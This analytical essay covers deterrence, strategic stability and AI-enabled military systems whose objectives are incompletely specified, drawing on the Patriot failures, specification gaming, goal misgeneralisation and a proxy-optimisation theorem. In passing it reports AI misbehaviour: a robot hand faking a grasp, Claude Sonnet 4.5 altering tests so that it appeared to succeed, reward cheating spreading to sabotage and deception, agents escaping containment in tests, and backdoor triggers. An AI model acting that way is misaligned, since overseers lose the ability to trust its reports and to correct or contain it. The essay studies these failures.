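# Deterrence and Strategic Stability Between AI-Enabled Military Systems With Incompletely Specified Objectives

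## Deterrence, strategic stability and the military use of AI

Deterrence means keeping an adversary from acting by making it expect harm or failure. Strategic stability is the condition in which no side has an incentive to strike first, even in a crisis. American strategists worked out both ideas in the 1950s and 1960s, when they most feared a Soviet nuclear attack. They had in mind a few human leaders in each capital who would weigh an attack's possible gains against its possible losses and hold back if the losses outweighed the gains.

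Armed forces now place trained models between leaders and the events they have to judge. An AI-enabled military system is a weapon, cyber agent, planning aid or warning system whose outputs depend on such a model, whether or not a human approves each action. Nobody can write down everything such a system should and should not do, and some of the harm it could cause would come from what its written objective omits, which is one form of specification failure. It is an open question whether deterrence and stability survive when rival states both depend on these systems.

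A separate argument about deterrence and AI concerns how to stop a rival from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Townhall's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former nuclear war planner wants the United States to make sabotage of such a project a credible risk. The stability question, by contrast, arises from systems that armed forces already own and use.

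### Punishment, denial and the basic condition

Under deterrence by punishment, the defender threatens to retaliate after an attack, as a nuclear power does when it promises to answer an attack on its cities in kind. Under deterrence by denial, the defender makes an attack likely to fail, for example with minefields along a border, air defences around a base, or a computer network that is hard to break into. An attacker can see at least some of these defences, but it will take a threat of punishment seriously only if it believes the defender will decide to retaliate, which the defender might prefer not to do once the attack has happened. Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on punishment because no existing defence can stop a large missile attack.

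The logic of punishment fits into one inequality. Let G be what the attacker expects to gain, C the cost that retaliation would impose on it, and p the probability, in the attacker's own estimation, that retaliation will come. Deterrence holds when

G < p × C.

If an attack would bring a gain of G = 10, retaliation would inflict a loss of C = 100, and the probability of retaliation is p = 0.3, then the expected loss from attacking is 0.3 × 100 = 30. The attack's expected value is 10 − 30 = −20, so a leader who decides by expected value would not attack. The threat of retaliation can therefore deter an attack even when retaliation is unlikely. With these stakes, it fails only when p is below G/C, which is 0.1.

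All three quantities are the attacker's estimates, so a defender can deter by bluffing, or fail to deter despite excellent forces if the attacker doubts it will use them. Denial lowers the left-hand side by reducing G or the chance of obtaining it. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) write in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that some Cold War theories treated nuclear deterrence as usually straightforward, because a rational adversary would see that the costs of starting a war exceeded any conceivable benefit. They add that scholars and officials worried all along about exceptions.

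One exception arises because the inequality compares attacking with doing nothing and counts doing nothing as zero, which is often wrong in a crisis. A leader who fears that the other side is about to strike expects to lose something by waiting. If waiting seems to carry an expected loss of 25, then attacking, at −20, is the less bad choice, even though G, p and C have not changed. If a first strike would also destroy part of the force that would otherwise retaliate, C falls and attacking becomes more attractive.

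### Stability, second strikes and the security dilemma

Strategic stability, in its narrow sense, means that neither side is tempted to use nuclear weapons first because it fears that the other is about to. Thomas Schelling, the American strategist most closely associated with the idea, called a crisis stable if neither side has such a reason to strike first or thinks it has one. A related idea, arms race stability, concerns a slower form of the same fear, which leads states to build more weapons to avoid being at a disadvantage later.

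People also use "strategic stability" more loosely, to mean the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, or an international situation that does not tend towards war at all. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office on command and control, adopts an intermediate definition, in which no state believes that it can gain a decisive advantage through force, whether by a first strike or by escalating a conflict. American officials mostly use the narrow sense and Russian officials move between all of them, while Chinese officials have at times refused to apply the term to China, arguing that stability presupposes a nuclear balance. These differences matter for AI because a targeting aid that speeds up conventional bombing might make war more likely without changing the incentive to launch a nuclear first strike. The narrow sense is easier to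 test because it refers to a particular incentive that a system could create or remove.

On the classical view, the incentive to strike first is removed by second-strike capability, meaning forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. In the early 1950s the United States kept its bombers and atomic bombs at a few crowded airfields, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them together. Planners considered making the force harder to destroy. They also considered launching the bombers at the first sign of an attack, which would have forced a president to decide very quickly and on poor information. Missile submarines eased the problem, because a president who is confident that they will survive can afford to wait. In terms of the inequality, a survivable force keeps p × C high even after the attacker has struck. Schelling drew the uncomfortable conclusion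 that weapons that can only threaten the other side's society are good for stability, while weapons that can destroy its missiles are bad for it because they reward acting quickly.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that if AI systems could reliably locate mobile missile launchers or submerged submarines, they could destroy a state's confidence that it could retaliate, and so increase the incentive to strike first. Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Trinkunas and Lin have the same worry about cheap sensors combined with AI processing and precise conventional missiles. They also note that machine learning might help leaders pick real signals out of noise in a crisis, and that good cyber defences would keep leaders in contact with their forces. The contributors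 to the set of essays they introduce are, on the whole, pessimistic about the short to medium term. It is disputed whether survivable forces would be enough to keep the peace between states that rely on AI.

Submarine tracking also illustrates the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe, and the rival's response leaves both worse off. A navy may want better tracking only to protect its own ships. But the same sensors endanger the rival's second-strike force, and the rival has no good way to check what they are for, so it builds more missiles or keeps its existing ones on higher alert. In 1955 President Eisenhower tried to ease a similar dilemma with his Open Skies proposal, under which each side would have flown over the other's territory to confirm that it was not preparing an attack. The Soviet Union refused, arguing that the information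 could equally help a state plan a surprise attack.

### Escalation that nobody wanted

Two rivals can each prefer peace and still end up in a larger war. Strategists separate two ways in which this can happen.

Accidental escalation follows from an act that no responsible person intended. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 pilot on an air-sampling flight near the North Pole lost his way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort him home. If Soviet leaders had mistaken the flight for a last reconnaissance before an attack and acted on that belief, the escalation would have been accidental, because nobody had ordered the pilot to enter Soviet airspace.

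Inadvertent escalation occurs when an actor deliberately does something that unintentionally crosses an adversary's threshold. In the autumn of 1950, American-led forces crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border. Washington chose to do this and did not expect China to enter the war on a large scale, but China did.

Tighter control over crews and machines makes accidents rarer, but it does not stop an order carried out exactly as given from crossing an adversary's threshold. To avoid that, commanders need to know where the thresholds lie. The distinction between accidents and intended acts is somewhat less clear for an AI-enabled system, because its commanders may have approved what it does in general but would never have approved the particular thing it did.

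### Where armed forces use AI in late 2026

The largest known military use of AI is American targeting in the war with Iran. CNN (2026) reported on 31 August that the war had passed six months and that the two sides were trading strikes again after weeks of relative calm. The main tool is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, satellite imagery, intelligence reports and maps for commanders and analysts. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, with Maven speeding up the process. He cites an official's estimate that computer vision raised the number of targets operators could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, raised it to 5,000.

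Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day. If the official's figure applied in Iran, American forces could process targets nearly fifteen times as fast as they hit them, which suggests that something other than finding targets limited the campaign. These figures measure speed and volume and do not show how many of the targets were the right ones. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, is unimpressed because the bombing has not brought strategic success, and he compares the count of targets with the sorties and bomb tonnages of the Vietnam War. He thinks most military AI still consists of narrow applications that help people process data.

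Maven has nonetheless spread quickly. A senior Pentagon official said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). On 1 October, a new licence opened the system to every Marine Corps command, including the reserves; until then, only certain Marine units had access, and only over a single classified network (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

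The Pentagon has also used AI for planning and intelligence analysis in Iran, according to *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026). In Ukraine, both armies fly small drones in enormous numbers, but Steckler finds that every unmanned system there still needs at least one human pilot. AI helps with parts of the pilot's job. For example, if jamming cuts the link, it can keep the drone on course towards a target the pilot has already selected. Steckler cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

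The role of AI in cyber operations is harder to determine. Trinkunas and Lin note that the United States has acknowledged using cyber capabilities against Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025 and against Venezuela in January 2026, but those admissions do not establish what part AI played, if any. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* lists cyber operations among the tasks for which Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI decision aids, but gives no cases.

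One reported incident shows how an error by such an aid could lead to action against an adversary. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a CNN account based on four anonymous sources; neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command involved answered CNN's questions. According to these sources, in the spring of 2026 an analyst entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called the operation off. If the boarding had gone ahead and China had responded with force, the escalation would have been inadvertent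 rather than accidental, because officers would have boarded the ship deliberately, acting on the chatbot's error. Requiring human approval for each act would not have caught the error, since humans were already approving every step.

### The American strategy of January 2026

A memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, sets out the policy behind the American expansion. In it the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes military AI as a race "for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

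AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's goals match what people want from it. The memorandum does not define the term and elsewhere uses "aligned" to mean consistent with a policy, so the word may not carry its technical meaning in this sentence. The technical meaning still fits the context better. If it is correct, the department has knowingly accepted, for the sake of speed, some gap between what commanders want and what their systems do.

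In his memorandum, Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. A monthly board may waive any non-statutory requirement, and contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use". Future funding is to depend mainly on measures of a system's use and its effect on missions. One of the seven lead projects is for AI agents in battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Project Grant, is meant to turn deterrence from "static postures and speculation" into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memorandum does not explain what that pressure would consist of or who would interpret the results.

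Orders of this sort are harder to carry out than to issue. Steckler notes that the Army needed twelve years to replace a fitness test, and he expects procurement rules, poor data and a weak industrial base to slow AI adoption as long as there is no major war. Rivals, though, respond to what they believe is happening. China's State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield, and he cited AI-directed strikes in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. His claim is stronger than Steckler's evidence supports, but it is the sort of belief that drives a security dilemma whether or not it is accurate.

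### Nuclear command

There is much less public evidence of AI inside nuclear command. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems or into the formal procedure for deciding on nuclear use. Nine months later Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence, operations and office work, though some work continued, including on AI for the cyber security of nuclear command networks. Existing US early-warning systems are semi-automated. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the current modernisation of NC3 is making the question of how to add AI to these systems more pressing.

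Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute is less calm about the signs. She wrote in February, according to The Straits Times, that both the United States and China were showing signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The disagreement may partly be about which systems count as part of nuclear command. The American Air Force alone owns over 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could. Shanahan considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter through these neighbouring systems, and he worries that leaders will not know when it has shaped what they see. Readers of the false report on the Chinese ship were in a similar position, because the report followed the usual format and gave no sign that a chatbot had supplied its main finding.

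In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding and does not cover the warning, analysis and advice that lead up to those decisions. Outsiders may also find it harder to follow what the Pentagon does next. Its Chief Digital and AI Office has become the SIO after a rebranding that President Trump ordered. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in late November that experts were urging the department to publish the kind of information about the SIO that the old office used to supply.

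## What it means for a military objective to be incompletely specified

The Pentagon's AI office defines alignment in its lexicon as a measure of how well a model's behaviour reflects human preferences or values, according to a footnote in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. This definition supports the technical reading of "imperfect alignment" in the January strategy. Explaining how a system's behaviour comes to depart from those preferences or values requires distinguishing three objectives.

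The intended objective is what the commanders want. The specified objective is what somebody wrote down or rewarded. The learned objective is what the trained system pursues, as far as its behaviour shows. For example, an air force might intend its drones to find enemy missile launchers. It might reward them for each launcher that an analyst confirms, but end up with drones that look for the fuel trucks that stood next to launchers in the training pictures.

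The objective in that example has two gaps. First, an analyst can mistake a decoy for a real target and confirm it, so the reward does not quite match what the air force wanted. Second, a drone that looks for fuel trucks would have scored well throughout training, and nothing in the reward indicated that the trucks were not the target.

### Specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome" (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, *Specification gaming*, 2020). In one of their examples, designers wanted a robotic arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the red block upside down instead.

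Height was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what the designers wanted. A fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Including height, that makes three conditions, and Krakovna and colleagues remark that it is easy to miss one.

People often find it easier to recognise success than to describe it, so one remedy is to have them judge a system's behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a method in which a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program works out which reward would explain the person's choices, and the system trains on that reward. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these choices, and its backflip was more elegant than that of a robot trained on a reward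 function the researchers had spent two hours writing.

The same method produced a robotic hand that only appeared to grasp things. Its task was to pick up an object, but it moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on the evaluators' screens. The specified objective was the evaluators' approval, which depended on what they could see. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

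In both cases the designers relied on an assumption without noticing it. Krakovna and colleagues think most such assumptions are details that never occurred to anyone, and a stronger system is more likely to find them.

### Goal misgeneralisation

The second gap, between the specified objective and the learned one, can occur even when the specification is right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that is trained on a reward R and then meets changed conditions. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent then scores badly on R while still acting capably, apparently in pursuit of a different reward, R′. The paper calls R the "intended objective"; here, R is the specified objective and R′ is the learned one.

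Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same score every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

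A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the coin mattered little. The trained agent collected it in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels. That is a small change, but designers can make it only if they know which coincidence to remove from the training data. The designers of a military system would have to guess which regularities of peacetime training will not hold in war.

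Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe a case that more closely resembles a military one. In a small grid world, an agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned nothing but destroyed any monster that ran into them. The researchers trained one agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then let it play for 200 steps. In the longer games it often destroyed all the monsters, which made more shields useless, yet it kept collecting them at the expense of apples. The effect was partial, and an agent trained on 100-step games did not show it.

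Whether goal misgeneralisation counts as a specification failure depends on what the specification includes. Krakovna and colleagues include the choice of training environment, which would make the coin's fixed position a specification mistake. Shah and colleagues use a narrower sense, in which the specification was correct but the agent learned a different goal. The narrower sense is more useful to a weapons buyer because it identifies what to fix. Rewriting the reward would not have fixed the coin agent, which needed different training levels.

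### Failures that look similar

A system can also do harm for other reasons. One way to sort them is to ask what change would have prevented the harm. If code that met its written requirements would have prevented it, the fault was a software bug. If a more capable system with the same objective would have prevented it, the problem was a lack of capability.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between a lack of capability and a wrong goal with an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. In training, it learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which would usually have scored about zero. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it still navigated expertly, but it followed that partner and scored worse than if it had stood still. CNAS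 makes the same point about weapons, arguing that greater capability could make a targeting system that has learned the wrong targets better at finding them.

Enemy tampering is harder to rule out. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, lists poisoned training data, false sensor readings and hidden triggers that make a model act against its operators in certain conditions. CNAS notes that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, so investigators may be unable to tell them apart from behaviour alone. They would need to know how the model was trained and who had access to it.

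Finally, a system may faithfully carry out a bad order. If a commander wants to bomb a dam and the system helps, the three objectives agree and the fault lies in what the commander wanted. A specification failure occurs only when the commander would reject the result.

### The Patriot failures

The American Patriot air-defence system is an imperfect test case for these distinctions because engineers wrote its rules by hand. It therefore had no learned objective and cannot illustrate goal misgeneralisation. But official inquiries have examined its failures in unusual detail.

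On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the congressional audit office, traced the failure to the computer's timekeeping. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count with only 24 bits of precision, so a tiny error grew the longer the system ran. After 100 hours, the error was about a third of a second, and the area in which the radar looked for the Scud had shifted by 687 metres. The shift would have been large enough to lose the target after about 20 hours.

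This is probably best described as a software bug, though the requirement may also have been incomplete. Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and to run for only a few hours in one place, and after one hour the shift was 7 metres. One could argue that the code met its requirement, and that the requirement omitted four days of continuous running against much faster targets.

The instructions to the crews were also incomplete. Four days before the attack, the Patriot project office warned users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting. It did not specify how many hours that meant, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

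In March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system misclassified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for identifying these missiles were based on many different types from around the world, so they were very broad. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

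The Tornado case is the clearest specification failure of the three Patriot cases, since the computer applied its criteria as written and nobody wanted the outcome. The lesson, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, is that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. But the British inquiry identified the criteria as only one of eight contributory factors. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit, and a working system would have prevented the engagement.

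*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found the crew had also followed its rules, firing in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures. No commander had wanted to destroy an allied aircraft, but the rules of engagement had much the same gap as the software. The crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

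The third case followed soon after. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) recounts it from the perspective of an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that the batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing. Interference then produced a false missile track on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the crews to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. There was no missile at the predicted location, and the interceptor destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

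The false track was a sensor fault, but the launch was a specification failure, because a one-sentence spoken order meant one thing to the officer and had a different effect on the machine. An Army board instead blamed the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unfair.

None of the 2003 labels is certain. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, said there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. It did find that Patriot's software and operating rules suited heavy missile attacks but fit this war poorly. The batteries engaged nine enemy missiles, probably all successfully, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. An inability to hit enemy missiles therefore explains very little of what went wrong.

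### Why military objectives are hard to complete

Some of what commanders want cannot be written down as a fixed rule. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The law sets no numerical threshold for "excessive," and whether the harm from striking a particular building would be excessive can change when a school reopens next door. Limits on escalation depend on what the adversary will tolerate, which commanders may misjudge, as U.S. leaders did in Korea.

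Training cannot easily fill the gaps in a written objective, because an enemy has good reason to act in ways the training did not cover. Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a decision aid that is rewarded in training for advice that fits existing doctrine, and then gives poor advice against an enemy who fights irregularly. They also imagine one that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. Both hypothetical cases closely resemble the coin and hand examples.

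Suppose a government tells an air-defence system to minimise losses to its own side. The system detects an aircraft that, with probability q, is an attacker that will kill 50 people on the ground. Otherwise, it is a foreign airliner with 150 people on board. If the system holds fire, the expected loss is 50q lives. If it shoots, the expected loss is zero, because the passengers are not on its side. The system therefore shoots whenever q is above zero.

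The authors therefore add civilian lives to the sum, with a weight w relative to their own side's. The system now shoots only if

50q > 150w(1 − q).

With w = 1, the system has to be more than 75 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile. With w = 0.1, it needs to be only about 23 per cent sure. Somebody has to choose w, and neither the original order nor the law provides it. Even then, the authors have more to add:

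| Clause the authors add | Case it still misses |
|---|---|
| Count civilian deaths at a fixed weight. | An enemy bomber flies close to an airliner for protection. |
| Never shoot at an aircraft that identifies itself as friendly or civilian. | An attacker transmits a civilian code. |
| If an aircraft does not identify itself, shoot only if it flies like a missile the enemy is known to own. | The enemy bought a new missile last month. |
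| Keep some interceptors in reserve in case the enemy sends decoys. | A real attack gets through while the reserve sits unused. |
| Do not shoot at aircraft outside national airspace. | A bomber launches its missiles from beyond the border. |
| Shoot across the border at any aircraft that supports an attack. | The aircraft also provides a nuclear power's early warning, and its loss looks like the start of a first strike. |
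| Ask an officer before shooting at a nuclear power's aircraft. | Jamming cuts the link with a minute to go. |

Whoever writes the objective could end it with "do what the commander would want", but that only refers to the intended objective and leaves the system to work out what it is. Even "losses" needs a time limit. A system that counts losses over ten minutes will miss the later losses from a war its own shot starts, while one that counts them over a year has to predict how another government will react.

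### The case that misalignment is likelier in national security

CNAS argues that misalignment may be both more likely and more harmful in national-security use. Part of its reasoning is that conflict is full of friction, deception and rapid change, so systems will often face situations unlike those in their training, and that adversaries will try to disrupt the systems. This is a good reason to expect hidden misalignment to surface more often in military systems, but it does not show that they will have more of it to begin with.

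The argument also covers how misalignment arises. Developers have mostly trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless. National-security work sometimes requires a model to keep information from users without clearance, deceive an enemy or assist in the use of force, but only when someone with the right authority has approved it. CNAS considers training models for this work "a meaningfully harder problem", because the model has to learn these behaviours without carrying them over into settings where nobody has authorised them.

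Experiments give that worry some support. CNAS reports Anthropic's finding that models that learn to cheat for reward in one setting can become more prone to sabotage and deception in others. It also reports that this wider misbehaviour did not follow when the training presented the cheating as acceptable. Models may therefore be able to learn that some conduct is permitted only in certain settings, which is roughly what armed forces would need. CNAS also suggests that stories about military AI turning on its operators might influence models in military settings, but this is more speculative.

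CNAS acknowledges that research into whether military contexts make models more likely to misbehave is limited, so for now its conclusion rests mainly on civilian experiments. In March, it also reported that the misalignment observed so far had been worse in experiments than in deployed systems. But later that year, Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, also from CNAS, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had each disclosed over the summer that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests.

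### Human orders are incomplete too

Military orders never cover every situation that soldiers might face. Armies therefore train soldiers to understand an order's purpose, issue rules of engagement about when they may use force, and leave the rest to their judgement. On this view, incomplete objectives are normal, and a machine needs only to fill the gaps about as well as a competent lieutenant would.

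The order before the loss of the F/A-18, "Bring your launchers to ready," shows what a lieutenant contributes. A human gunner would have readied the launchers and waited because he would have understood why officers give that order, which Patriot could not do. Hawley says that algorithms like Patriot's have little capacity to handle ambiguous situations, so the operators have to resolve them, if they have the time and expertise.

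Language models are much better placed than Patriot was to interpret an order, and a current model would probably have understood what the officer meant. They are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, can be given a purpose in ordinary prose, and can reply to an unclear order with a question. Developers also write specifications for them, somewhat like rules of engagement, that set out whose instructions take priority and what the model must not do.

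A model can understand an instruction and still not act on it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model, ten examples of sums in which it had to ask the user for two unknown numbers. The prompt also told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" A current model would probably not make that mistake, but subtler versions still occur. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered the tests for a coding task so that it appeared to have succeeded, even when its instructions forbade this.

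Krakovna and colleagues note that people cheat too, and give the example of a student who copies homework. But a soldier deciding whether to shoot at a target he is unsure of knows he may have to answer for it, and he has his own reasons not to kill someone on his own side or start a war. Training can make a model hesitate in similar situations. Whether it also hesitates in situations the training left out depends on what it learned, which its owner may not know.

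The reply also assumes that human operators will be able to exercise judgement when it is needed. In 2003 people were at the consoles, and one general described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says that after 1991 the Army reduced its crews' experience and training, and he concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

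After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This restored a human decision, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask for permission. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight, though it was never tested because no more missiles came.

Soldiers also differ from one another, which gives an army some protection against a badly worded order. If one crew misreads it, the crew at the next battery may not. Batteries that run the same model, however, are likely to misread it in the same way. CNAS recommends that agencies consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another. Using two models would restore some of the variety, though less than it seems if both were trained on much the same text.

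## How optimisation pressure turns omissions into behaviour

An incomplete objective can sit in a system for years without hurting anyone. Suppose an army rewards a planning aid for getting fuel to its brigades quickly, and nobody thinks to mention that ambulances use the same roads. If the aid can only choose among the three routes the army has always used, the omission hardly matters. If it can reschedule every convoy and recommend road closures, it will probably find that fuel moves fastest when nothing else is on the road. The two cases have the same written objective but differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system, its training or its competition with rivals pushes towards a high score on that objective.

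The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a measure becomes a worse guide to something when people start aiming at the measure itself. The Pentagon's January strategy may be an example, because it ties future funding partly to how much people use a system. A programme office whose budget depends on user numbers can raise them by ordering people to log in.

### The theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out one version of this mathematically. In their model, a designer cares about L features of the world, called attributes, and a state of the world, s, is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute. The true value of a state, U(s), rises with every attribute. A machine changes the state on the designer's behalf, but its proxy objective includes only J of the attributes, where J < L.

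All the attributes draw on a shared resource, such as money or time. Once the resource is fully in use, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The machine raises the proxy step by step until it is as high as the resource allows.

If this process settles, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resource on an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher, so the process would not have settled. This holds even if the machine is not hostile to what it uses up.

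Ending at the floor may be tolerable if the floor is not too bad. The main theorem identifies when it is intolerable. Write the resource limit as C(s) ≤ 0, pick any level of true value u, however low, and consider the states that are both possible and worth at least u:

{ s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u }.

If the set of possible states worth at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, and at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor, then maximising the proxy eventually drives true value down to u or below. This holds whichever attributes the proxy includes and however the machine maximises it. Compactness means, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Where compactness fails, a machine can maximise some incomplete proxy without this result.

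Diminishing returns can make the set compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value it adds per unit of the shared resource. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity approaches zero as the attribute grows, provided that true value and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that an extra unit of any attribute always requires at least some fixed amount of the resource. Their example is a website that ranks posts, where true value depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of these attributes as the proxy, and each time the true value eventually fell below its starting point.

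### A worked illustration

In this invented example, a commander divides 100 units of effort between military effect, a, and restraint, b, so a + b = 100. The true value is √a + √b, so both have diminishing returns. The proxy is √a, because whoever wrote the objective left restraint out.

| Effect (a) | Restraint (b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
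| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The campaign starts out too cautious, so raising the proxy also raises true value until effort is evenly split. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true value falls. The last five units have the worst trade-off: they add about a quarter of a point to the proxy and lower true value by two points.

A trial that stopped at the second row would show the proxy and the true value rising together. That would be good evidence that the proxy worked, but only over the range tested. Even weak optimisation is not always safe, because a campaign that began at an even split would lose value from the first step.

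The loss here is limited because restraint cannot fall below zero, and a campaign with no restraint is still worth 10. The theorem's unlimited losses are possible only if an omitted attribute can fall much further. The absence of nuclear war may be such an attribute, since the harm from a nuclear war would outweigh any gain from striking a list of conventional targets.

The model does not include how long optimisation takes, and real systems run out of fuel, time or authority long before they reach the highest possible score. The outcome also depends on how limited the resource is. A more accurate missile can destroy a launcher and spare the school next door, improving both effect and restraint, and the trade-off between them begins when such improvements run out.

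Even so, the illustration helps show how a wrong objective differs from ordinary unreliability. An unreliable system would move erratically up and down the table. CNAS argues that an unreliable system may correct its own mistakes, whereas a misaligned one may take sustained, mutually reinforcing actions towards the wrong objective and is more likely to counteract attempts to correct it.

### What the model implies for prevention

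Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy in which the machine leaves every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is also a gain in true value. But the machine then has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, which they concede is hard. The remedy can also rule out doing anything useful. In the illustration, holding restraint at 80 would also hold effect at 20, so the campaign would never improve.

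The other remedy is to let people revise the proxy at regular intervals or switch the machine off. On its own, this guarantees very little. The machine might ruin an omitted attribute for a negligible gain before anyone reacts, so the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The guarantee improves if the machine is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only when it gets as much of the mentioned ones as it can in return. People can then put the most sensitive attributes into the proxy, let the machine make a limited change, and reassess.

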